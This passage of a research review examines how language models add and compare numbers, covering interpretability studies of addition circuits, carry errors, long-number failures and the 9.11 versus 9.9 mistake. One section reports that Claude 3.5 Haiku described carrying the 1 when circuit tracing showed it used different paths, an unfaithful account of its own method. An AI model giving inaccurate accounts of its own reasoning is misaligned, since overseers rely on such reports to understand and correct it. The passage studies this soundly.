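Both accounts concern sums stated on their own, such as "8+6". A model could still contradict itself if it used a different procedure for "six months after August". In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for separate procedures in Llama 3.1 8B and found a shared one.

According to Feucht and colleagues, the model finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 8+6=14 with its ordinary base-10 addition mechanism, and converting 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though earlier work had shown that it represents the months on a circle with 12 positions, where going halfway round would give the same answer.

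Their main evidence comes from patching between the two kinds of question. When they copied the relevant activations in layer 18 from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and such transfers worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly. When they copied activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers from month questions gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers with an extra hundred, and never gave a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is March. So at layer 18 the model has a sum but has not yet turned it into a month. Similar experiments worked for weekdays and hours.

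The researchers traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much as the rotation account predicts. One with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June. Two others respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifts probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

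These 28 neurons do only part of the addition. All the other layers kept working in both tests, and most of the errors were on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the search missed some neurons with long periods.

A model with a shared adder can still give inconsistent answers, because it also has to convert the sum into an answer such as a month. Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the interval was at most a year, and most of its errors came where the answer passed the end of the cycle. When it answered incorrectly, patching often revealed the correct sum inside the network, such as 30 for the question about twenty months after October. The model can turn 14 into February, but it could not do the same kind of conversion as explicit arithmetic, by finding the remainder after dividing by 7, 12 or 24.

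A network can learn to reuse the same adder for different kinds of problems, even though the next-token loss does not require it. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer network from scratch on addition modulo 59. Some problems gave two numbers, and others used variables whose values appeared earlier in the text, such as b=17 followed by b+19. The network first learned to add plain numbers, then learned to look up variables and feed their values into the same block of neurons. The researchers had removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, and the network still got 99.4% of a test set of such pairs right.

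In that network, sharing one adder was probably easier to learn than a second adder would have been. But the network failed to generalise to problems with two variables when these were less than about a fifth as common in training as problems with plain numbers. In ordinary text, some contexts that call for addition are far rarer than that.

### How a network represents a carry

When every number is one token, the model writes all the digits of the answer at once. Addition is harder for models that use a token for each digit, because they write the answer from left to right and must work out the carry into each digit before writing the digits to its right.

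Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as it added three ten-digit numbers. At school, a carry is a whole number that comes from the column to the right. Wen and colleagues found that the network's activations vary smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential, which takes all the columns to the right into account:

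Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the one after)/100 + …

For 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential at the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1+3+1+1 = 6.

On this account, the network estimates the carry potential with a small random error and then in effect rounds it down. If the true value is 0.98, an estimate that is 0.03 too high produces a carry that should not be there, whereas the same error at 1.51 changes nothing. Off-by-one errors in a digit were most common where the carry potential was close to a whole number and rarest halfway between, as expected if the typical error of the estimate were about 0.05. Activations near a threshold also took a smaller artificial push to change the digit than activations far from one.

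The model appears to go wrong in the carry rather than in the addition within a column. The researchers got 96.0% of digits right when they combined the true carry with the column sum read from the activations, but only 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with the carry read from the activations. This may be why Sun and colleagues could recover correct digits that a model failed to write, since an activation close to a threshold contains information about both candidates.

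These results show that a network can work out a carry, which people think of as all-or-nothing, by estimating a continuous quantity. The sums were much longer than 36+59, so the results don't show whether a model also rounds a carry when it adds two small numbers.

### 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The models above are small, and outside researchers can inspect them freely. Anthropic researchers traced the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using a larger set of units, called features. Few features are active at once, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers then traced which features influenced one another on the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

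The calculation ran along parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for the last digits fed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The size estimate can be off by any amount less than 5, and the right number will still be the closest.

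The network needs an intermediate step that responds to particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. It could not directly build a single detector for sums ending in 5. In a simple network, a feature is active when a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature were active for both 1+4 and 2+3. The same four contributions also make up 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of those sums must exceed the threshold too, although neither equals 5.

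To test the traced paths, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed individual groups of features in the real model. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The two paths are therefore largely separate. The exact wrong answers are still hard to predict. For example, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which the researchers could not neatly explain.

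The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), shows that the model uses the 6-and-9 feature well beyond explicit sums. The feature was active in a table of costs that rise by a fixed amount, and in astronomical records where a measurement started at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. It was also active just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can work out the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. As in Llama, the model uses the same mechanism for addition in different kinds of text.

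### The model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude for 36+59 in a chat. After it answered 95, they asked how it got there, and it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how Claude had computed the answer in the chat, and found the same paths as before, with no sign of the carrying method it had described.

The description is partly accurate, since the model does have a step that takes 6 and 9 to a final 5. But the trace contains no carry and no separate sum of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned to add and to explain addition. Training adjusted its parameters until its answers were right, while its explanations came from texts by people who had carried the 1.

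A model's correct explanation of a method is therefore not evidence that the model used that method. The philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) makes the broader point that people who can explain a procedure can usually carry it out, and that their explanation normally reflects what they do. In a language model, the two abilities can rest on separate mechanisms, so success at one is weaker evidence of success at the other than it is in people.

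But the example does not show that the model was lying, because there is no evidence that it had any access to its method and chose to misreport it. Both methods give 95, so the model did not contradict itself about arithmetic either. The example is also weak evidence about steps that a model writes *before* its answer, because the model can use those steps to reach the answer. Claude gave its explanation afterwards, when it could no longer affect the result. This is also a single case, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

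### Whether the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement between the "many partial rules" and "one general algorithm" accounts comes from describing the same mechanism at different levels. If one ignores the low values, a wave with period 10 that peaks at numbers ending in 5 becomes the rule "the result ends in 5", and a wave with a long period becomes a rule about a range. A neuron that Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a partial rule can therefore be one component of the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already found a similar split, in which slow waves mainly estimate the size of the answer and fast ones determine properties such as whether it is even.

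Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves, but that others, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, have no simple description of that kind.

The remaining disagreement is about coverage. Rotation works the same way for every pair of numbers, while separately learned rules can have gaps. The evidence so far suggests something in between, a general adder that is used in many contexts but has some parts that are less reliable than others. Queloz and Beckmann are right that finding crude rules does not rule out a sound procedure, because the procedure can be made of crude rules. For example, neither an estimate near 92 nor a last digit of 5 is enough to give the answer, but together they give exactly 95. However, they also call the mechanism in Llama "truly general and reliable", which is an overstatement because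 the model gets 18% of its month questions wrong.

Whether this amounts to a coherent model of addition depends on which related facts one compares. Adding by rotation gives the same answer for 36+59 and 59+36, because the order in which angles are added doesn't matter, and Claude's feature for 6 and 9 responds to them in either order. Rules that depend on only the first or second number don't guarantee matching answers. None of these studies measured how often a model's answer changes when the numbers are swapped, but accuracy limits how often it can. Llama 3.1 8B gets 98.0% of two-digit sums right, so it can give different answers for at most about 4% of such pairs. For GPT-J, the limit is about 39%.

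Addition and subtraction seem less closely linked. The helix works almost as well for subtracting 23 as for adding, so the two operations share a representation of numbers. But Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation. A fault in one of those neurons could make a model output 94 for 36+59 while still getting 95−59 right, and none of the mechanisms found so far would detect the conflict.

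## Why models fail to add long numbers

The studies of addition circuits mostly used sums whose answer fits into a single token. A 50-digit answer takes at least 17 tokens, and a model writes them from left to right, although carries move from right to left. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, on numbers from 1 to 100 digits long. For each length, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer." This instruction rules out written steps in the reply, but some of these are reasoning models, which may work through a sum before replying.

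Most of the models made a noticeable number of mistakes when adding 20-digit numbers. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

### Misaligned numbers and wrong carries

Most of the wrong answers look like one of two mistakes in the column method taught at school. One is to line up the numbers wrongly. The sum on the left is correct, and in the one on the right the second number has slipped one place to the right:

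```
   555555         5555550
 + 123456        + 123456
 --------        --------
   679011         5679006
```

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

The other mistake is a wrong carry when a column adds up to 9 or 10. In 352+241, the tens add up to 9, so there is no carry and the answer is 593. A model that carries anyway starts its answer with 6. In 358+244, the units add up to 12, so the tens add up to 5+4+1=10 and the answer is 602. A model that misses this carry starts with 5. The researchers counted the first wrong digit from the left as a carry error if it was one too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or if it was one too low and that column added up to 10.

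These two patterns cover 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude's errors were mostly wrong carries, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers. The classification describes only the answers, and a model can produce an answer that looks misaligned without lining up any columns.

The carry errors fit Wen and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-4B makes mistakes most often when the carry potential is close to a whole number. The carry potential is between 0.9 and 1 if the column to the right adds up to 9, and between 1 and 1.1 if it adds up to 10.

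### Why multiples of three are easier for GPT-5

GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into three-digit tokens from the left, and any leftover digits form a shorter last token. The number 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, but 1234567890 becomes 123, 456, 789 and 0. The token 123 therefore counts millions in the first number but tens of millions in the second, because each token's place value depends on the length of the last token. When the number of digits is a multiple of three, every token is full and this problem doesn't arise. GPT-5 got clearly more sums right at those lengths, especially when the numbers were long.

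The models also tended to shift numbers by the length of one token, which suggests that they make errors in tracking their position in the sequence of tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which both seem to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, have one token per digit and typically shifted a number by one place. Models with one-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often, perhaps because they have three times as many tokens to align.

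### Occasional slips

Suppose a model gets every ordinary column right but makes an error on each borderline carry with probability p, independently of the others. It gets one borderline carry right with probability 1 − p, so with n of them

P(correct sum) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a 100-digit sum has about 20. If the error rate per borderline column is p = 1%, the chance of getting the whole sum right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For a ten-digit sum with two borderline columns, the chance is 98%.

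Bie and colleagues checked this on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries. They set p to match each model's error rate on these sums, so the test was whether the first error came where the formula predicted. Gemma 3 27B matched the prediction closely. Several other models made fewer errors on the last borderline carry than the formula predicted.

The formula fits less well across different lengths. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested four models on addition without tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of its sums right at about 344 digits, Claude Sonnet 4 at 244, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 79 and Grok 4 at 73. All four models were more accurate on shorter sums than they would be if errors were independent, and their accuracy then fell more steeply as the sums got longer. With independent errors, a model that gets half of its 344-digit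 sums right should get about 71% right at half that length (the square root of 0.5).

Both results can be true, because the error rate may be roughly constant from one carry to the next within a sum but higher in longer sums. Hou and colleagues also counted misaligned answers as wrong, and a single misalignment makes the whole sum wrong. So a value of p measured on 20-digit sums would probably overestimate accuracy on 200-digit sums.

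A model with p = 1% has something that works like the carrying rule and occasionally misapplies it. A model without the rule would do no better than guessing on borderline carries, even in short sums. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes what looks like the second kind of model. A prompt made Qwen3-32B add numbers one column at a time, removing the last digits, working out the new carry and extending the answer. The model removed the digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its new carry was right in only 49.4%, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. Yet it got 39% of 35-digit sums right with this prompt, compared with 26% when it answered directly. With so many wrong carries, the written procedure alone can't have produced the right answers, so the model apparently got many carries right in some other way.

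Finding the carry in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to read carries from the activations of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, as it added numbers of up to six digits. Dalton then replaced some of these activations with ones from a sum with the opposite carry. In 64 trials, the model never gave the answer that the swapped carry should have produced. The model may not use the carry in the form that the probes detect, or Dalton may have replaced the wrong activations.

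### How far ahead a model looks

A model with one-digit tokens has to account for a carry that starts two columns to the right when it writes the 4 in 147+255=402. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that small models use only the next column to predict a carry. This is enough for 147+293, because the tens add up to 13 and always produce a carry. In 147+255 the tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. A model that ignores the units has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

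One study tested Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2 on three-digit sums. The models had trouble with the first digit mainly when the tens added up to 9. While Mistral and the larger Gemma were writing the first digit, probes recovered the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, which suggests these models had mostly not worked it out yet. When a model got the first digit wrong, the later digits often brought the answer closer to the correct sum. For 246+155=401, a model that started with 3 tended to write 391 instead of 301.

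A model with this limit should get about 95% of first digits right. Only a column sum of 9 is ambiguous, two random digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, and a guess is right half the time. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4% because they treat the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Mistral (94.0%) and the smaller Gemma (92.2%) are consistent with the 95% prediction. The larger Gemma got 98.8%, so it must often have taken the units into account.

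The strict version of this limit can't apply to larger models either. A 244-digit sum has about 24 columns whose digits add up to 9. A model that guessed at each of these columns would almost never get the sum right, but Claude Sonnet 4 got it right half the time. It must therefore look further ahead or work out the carries before it answers.

Even a small network has room for a much better addition procedure. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote one directly into the weights of small Qwen2.5 models instead of training them on sums. All ten of these models got every test sum right, up to 30 digits. A run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 could still make them fail, but such runs are rare in random numbers. So the trained models make errors on sums of this length because ordinary training didn't produce weights that add this reliably, not because the models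 lack capacity.

### Adding in the other order

A model that always added correctly would give the same answer to A+B and B+A. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested this on 50,000 pairs of sums, with numbers of up to 20 digits. They sampled ten answers to each sum and counted the pairs that a model got right in one order and wrong in the other. The table shows how many pairs met this condition in at least five of the ten samples, and how many met it in all ten:

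| Model | At least 5 of 10 samples | All 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,232 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5,402 | 432 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4,546 | 253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5,086 | 1,771 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,961 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 812 | 25 |

With the software set to take the most probable token, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B in the first column rises to 13,324, or 27% of pairs. (The paper's abstract says "up to 20%", which is close to the average of the three small models under this setting.)

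Surprisingly, the larger Llama models did worse than the smaller ones. This may be because the test counts a pair only if the model is reliably right in one of the two orders. Llama 3.1 8B got only 43% of sums right, so it often failed in both orders, and the test excludes those pairs even if the two wrong answers differ.

Random slips can't explain the last column. If the order of the numbers made no difference to a model's chance of being right, it would get all ten answers right in one order and all ten wrong in the other for at most one pair in about 500,000. Llama 3.3 70B did so for 1,771 of 50,000 pairs, so the order must have systematically affected its answers for those pairs.

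Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rules of addition. When they replaced the digits with letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. Including the rules in the prompt did not help, and Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy at carrying, as judged by another model, fell from 74% to an average of 45%.

This conclusion seems too strong. A model could fail the letter test because it loses track while applying an unfamiliar code to every digit, and still have a sound method for ordinary digits. The order effects show that the method is not perfectly symmetric, but a model that estimates carries could make a slightly different error in each order, and the difference would matter only in borderline cases. Qwen2.5 72B got 96.1% of sums right and contradicted itself in all ten samples for only 0.05% of pairs, which is hard to explain if it had nothing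 like a general method.

### Losing a hundred while counting

Models' counting errors look different from their addition errors, even though counting is repeated addition of 1. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a string, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. The models typically counted correctly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, reached 317.

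Many wrong totals were off by a round amount, such as 50 or 100. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors, and its last digit stayed right. The model probably lost the hundred before it wrote the answer, rather than miswriting the hundreds digit, because it was still exactly 100 short in 31 of 62 errors when Dai and Fan asked for the total in words. If a model counts 200 items correctly and also reports 200 when there are 300, its answers imply that adding 100 items does not change the total.

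Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning did not raise the median limit, even though it typically used over 200 times as many tokens. They suggest that written notes don't help because the items are all alike, so a model can't match a note to a particular item. The columns of a sum are easier to tell apart.

### What running code repairs, and how newer models do

The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually added the numbers with a short Python script, which is exact at any length. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result. A model also has to copy the numbers into the script correctly. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a string of identical items into a tool call, and both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. Ordinary digits are probably easier to copy. Code also doesn't help with a sum that comes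 up in the middle of a text if the model doesn't run it.

Models from 2026 still do worse with longer numbers unless they reason first. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested three model families on 44 kinds of number problem, including addition. Accuracy fell from 76.6% on shorter inputs to 40.2% on longer ones for GPT-5.4, and from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 fell from 92.5% to 63.4% with minimal reasoning, but only from 86.4% to 85.0% with extended reasoning, which used 21 times as many tokens. Extended reasoning removed nearly all of the effect of length but added some errors on short inputs.

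In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but the answer key for that problem was slightly wrong then, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Multiplying numbers of that size by hand involves adding numbers of up to 17 digits, so these models can probably add numbers that long quite reliably. Nobody appears to have published results for them on the 100-digit test, so it is unclear how much further they can go without code.

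## Why models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9

The best-known numerical error of language models occurs when they compare two short decimals, a task that requires no carrying. In July 2024 the Chinese television contest *Singer 2024* ranked Sun Nan, with 13.8% of the online votes, ahead of the American singer Chanté Moore, with 13.11%. Chen reports in *Maths test stumps AI models* that some viewers joked that 13.11 was the larger number, and one suggested asking AI. People asked chatbots which number was larger, often using 9.11 and 9.9 instead of the vote shares, and many chatbots chose the wrong one.

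Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, reported that eight of 12 popular models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) lists two Chinese chatbots, Kimi and Doubao, among those that failed. But in Chen's report, Doubao answered correctly and explained that $9.90 is clearly more money than $9.11. The wording may have helped. If the question gave the number as 9.90, as Chen's headline does, even a model that wrongly compared 90 with 11 would have chosen correctly.

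In a post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave this error as the first example of "jagged intelligence", a term for the mix of impressive abilities and very simple failures in the same model. *Phrase*, an entry on the American Dialect Society's mailing list (ADS-L), dates the post to 25 July 2024.

The error matters for consistency because it conflicts with simple facts. Tencent's chatbot reached the right answer by working out that 9.11 − 9.9 is negative. A model that says 9.11 is larger contradicts itself if it can also do this subtraction, or if it accepts that 9.9 equals 9.90 and that 9.90 is more than 9.11.

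Leading models probably no longer make this mistake when asked plainly. By July 2025, 16x Eval, a company that makes software for comparing models, had found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered correctly. In August 2026 Ni still listed the error among the failures of the best models, but didn't report testing 9.11 against 9.9. In Ni's tests of decimal comparisons in general, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed accurate up to much greater lengths than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3. However, researchers have mostly looked for the cause in older open models, which don't change after release.

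### Whole numbers, versions and Bible verses

The simplest explanation, which Zhang gave in 2024, is that a model matches the 9s before the decimal point and then compares 11 with 9 as if they were whole numbers. Some models have written out this reasoning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether 9.11 or 9.8 was larger. It found the whole parts equal and concluded that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. A version they had trained to use tools ran one line of code and answered 9.8.

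Qwen wrote its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning could have led to the error. An explanation that a model gives afterwards is weaker evidence of the cause, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 showed. Xinmin Evening News' *13.8和13.11哪个大？* (2024) ("Which is bigger, 13.8 or 13.11?") quotes two chatbots that chose 13.11 but made different mistakes. StepFun's chatbot wrote that 0.11 is 11/100 and 0.8 is 8/100. Kimi, when asked to justify its choice, relied on the hundredths digit, which is 0 in 13.8 and 1 in 13.11.

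The model may also be treating the numbers as versions or dates instead of decimals. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and September 11 comes after September 9, so "9.11" would be the correct answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask. TechNode reports that ChatGPT and Kimi both switched to the right answer when users added "in terms of numerical value", which supports this explanation. A year later, 16x Eval found the opposite mistake when it asked which *version* was bigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and gave a mathematical explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also confused the version number with a decimal.

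Next-token training pushes a model to learn both the decimal order, in which 9.9 is larger than 9.11, and the version order, in which 9.11 comes after 9.9, since both occur in text. It also pushes the model to choose between them by context. But confusion with version numbers can't fully explain the errors. Qwen and StepFun's chatbot were explicitly discussing decimals when they made their mistakes, and such confusion wouldn't explain treating 0.8 as 8/100, which is wrong in any context.

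The best-known evidence for a mix-up comes from *Monitor*, which the research organisation Transluce published in October 2024. In it, Meng, Huang and colleagues described a tool for finding which neurons contribute to a model's answer. When they applied it to this error, they found neurons tied to Bible verses and to the September 11 attacks. Both associations make sense, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and Americans write September 11 as 9/11. Removing the neurons helped the model answer correctly.

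This shows that those neurons contributed to the error, but it doesn't show that the model was thinking about the Bible. A label like "Bible verses" describes text that activates a neuron, but the same neuron may also respond to section numbers, dates or anything else in which 11 comes after 8.

### Tokens and digits

Ni attributes the error to tokenization. Many tokenizers split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". According to Ni, the model compares the last tokens and concludes that 9.11 is larger. This is the whole-number explanation, but it adds that the model treats 11 as a whole number because the tokenizer makes it a single token.

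Tokenization may well make the mistake more likely, but a model can make it without a single token for 11. The Qwen models use one token per digit, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received the 11 as two tokens, and it still compared 11 with 8. Ni also points out that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini are good at different number tasks, as one would expect if their tokenizers caused their weaknesses. However, these models also differ in their training data and in many other ways.

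A related proposal is that models represent a number by its digits and don't represent its overall size well. The main evidence comes from *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024), which reports that Llama 3 8B's wrong answers tend to have most of their digits right. When the model gets the sum 132+238+324+139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than a closer number such as 831 or 834.

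They found a similar pattern when they asked the model to compare numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit. It got 6% of the comparisons wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model were comparing overall sizes, 121 and 821 should be much easier to tell apart than 121 and 128.

Levy and Geva then trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each digit of a number, the probe predicted a place on a circle with ten positions, like the circle with period 10 in GPT-J. On numbers up to 2,000 that they hadn't seen in training, the probes recovered every digit in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions got the exact number less than 1% of the time. Results were similar for the two models,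 even though Llama has a single token for each number up to 999 and Mistral has one token per digit.

It's less clear how this would produce the error with 9.11. A correct digit-by-digit comparison shows that 9.9 is larger, because its tenths digit is 9 and the tenths digit of 9.11 is 1. To get the wrong answer, the model must also misalign the digits, for example by treating the first 1 in 11 as a ten. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers, so their experiments can't show whether that happens. They also accept that models may hold other representations of the same number alongside the digits.

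### The same numbers in different formats

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the format of a prompt can change a model's answer. Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. In a question-and-answer format, with "Q" before the question and "A" where the answer should begin, the model always chose 9.11. In the official chat format, it chose 9.11 at least 95% of the time. In a plain format, with the question followed by the word "Answer", it always chose 9.8.

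The tokenizer splits the same digits in the same way in each format, so tokenization can't be the whole cause of the error, although it could still be one of several conditions for it.

Sandoval used activation patching to find where in the model the formats lead to different answers. Copying all of a layer's activations from the plain format into the question-and-answer format made the model write gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads in layer 10, of the model's 32 layers, made it choose 9.8. Copying that output in the other direction, from the question-and-answer format into the plain format, made it choose 9.11. Doing the same at layers 9 and 11 had no such effect.

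The evidence for the effect of layer 10 is much weaker than the paper's numbers make it look. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times and gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7 to 100% for the repair's success rate. But all the trials used temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Repeating a prompt at this setting should give the same answer every time, so 1,000 trials provide hardly more evidence than one, and they can't be used to estimate how often the repair would work on other questions.

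Sandoval did try four other pairs of numbers, with these results:

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Repair at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Works |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Fails |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Not needed |

So the model made the error on only two of the five pairs, and the repair worked on one of those two. These results don't match the paper's statement that the repair works whenever the error occurs, in "80% of tested pairs". Sandoval suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because two-digit numbers have different tokens. This seems unlikely, because Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for 10, as it does for 9.

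The simplest explanation, that a model always reads the digits after the point as whole numbers, does not fit the three pairs without an error. Such a model would get those wrong too, because 12 is more than 7, 85 is more than 9 and 25 is more than 4. Both pairs that produced errors contain .11. An association with September 11 could explain one of them but not the other, and two failures are too few to establish a pattern.

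There are other reasons for caution. An appendix gives the question-and-answer prompt as the example of the format that works, whereas the main text reports that this format fails. Sandoval also finds that any eight of layer 10's 16 even-numbered attention heads are enough for the repair, but no combination of odd-numbered heads is. Such a clean division is surprising because the numbering of heads has no obvious significance in the network's design, and the finding rests on one model and one question. Finally, both runs in the patching experiment compare the same two numbers, so the copied activations might carry the conclusion that 9.8 is larger rather than restore the model's ability to compare the numbers. Copying from a run with different numbers would help distinguish these possibilities.

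Sandoval also tried steering eight neurons that were most active in the chat format, but this never corrected the answer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Transluce, which selected neurons differently.

### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

A model may also represent the right comparison internally and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) studied this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, using questions that mix two notations. Language models can correctly convert 5.7 × 10² to 570 and say that 580 is larger than 570. But even GPT-4.1, a leading model from 2025 that doesn't reason before answering, makes mistakes on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A model that chose 5.7 × 10² would contradict its correct answers to the two simpler questions.

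The researchers generated pairs of numbers with two to nine digits before the decimal point and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. They showed each model one solved example, then asked which of two new numbers was larger. On 1,600 questions, GPT-4.1 got 94.2% right and GPT-4.1-mini got 92.1%. Seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters got between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

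They then looked for the answer inside the seven open models. For this they left out the solved example, gave each model only the question, and recorded the activations h at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would begin its answer. On 8,000 training questions, they fitted a probe of the form

P(a > b) = σ(w·h + c),

where a and b are the two numbers, w is a list of weights, c is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. On new questions, the probes identified the larger number with 93.5 to 98.9% accuracy.

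Yuchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the same kind of question, in one case with the ordinary loss on the answer text and in another with an additional term:

total loss = text loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The probe loss is high when a probe, attached about nine tenths of the way through the network, can't tell which number is larger. Training therefore pushes the model to represent the comparison more clearly as well as to write the right answer. The results on the test questions, in per cent, were:

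| Model | Own answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
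| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

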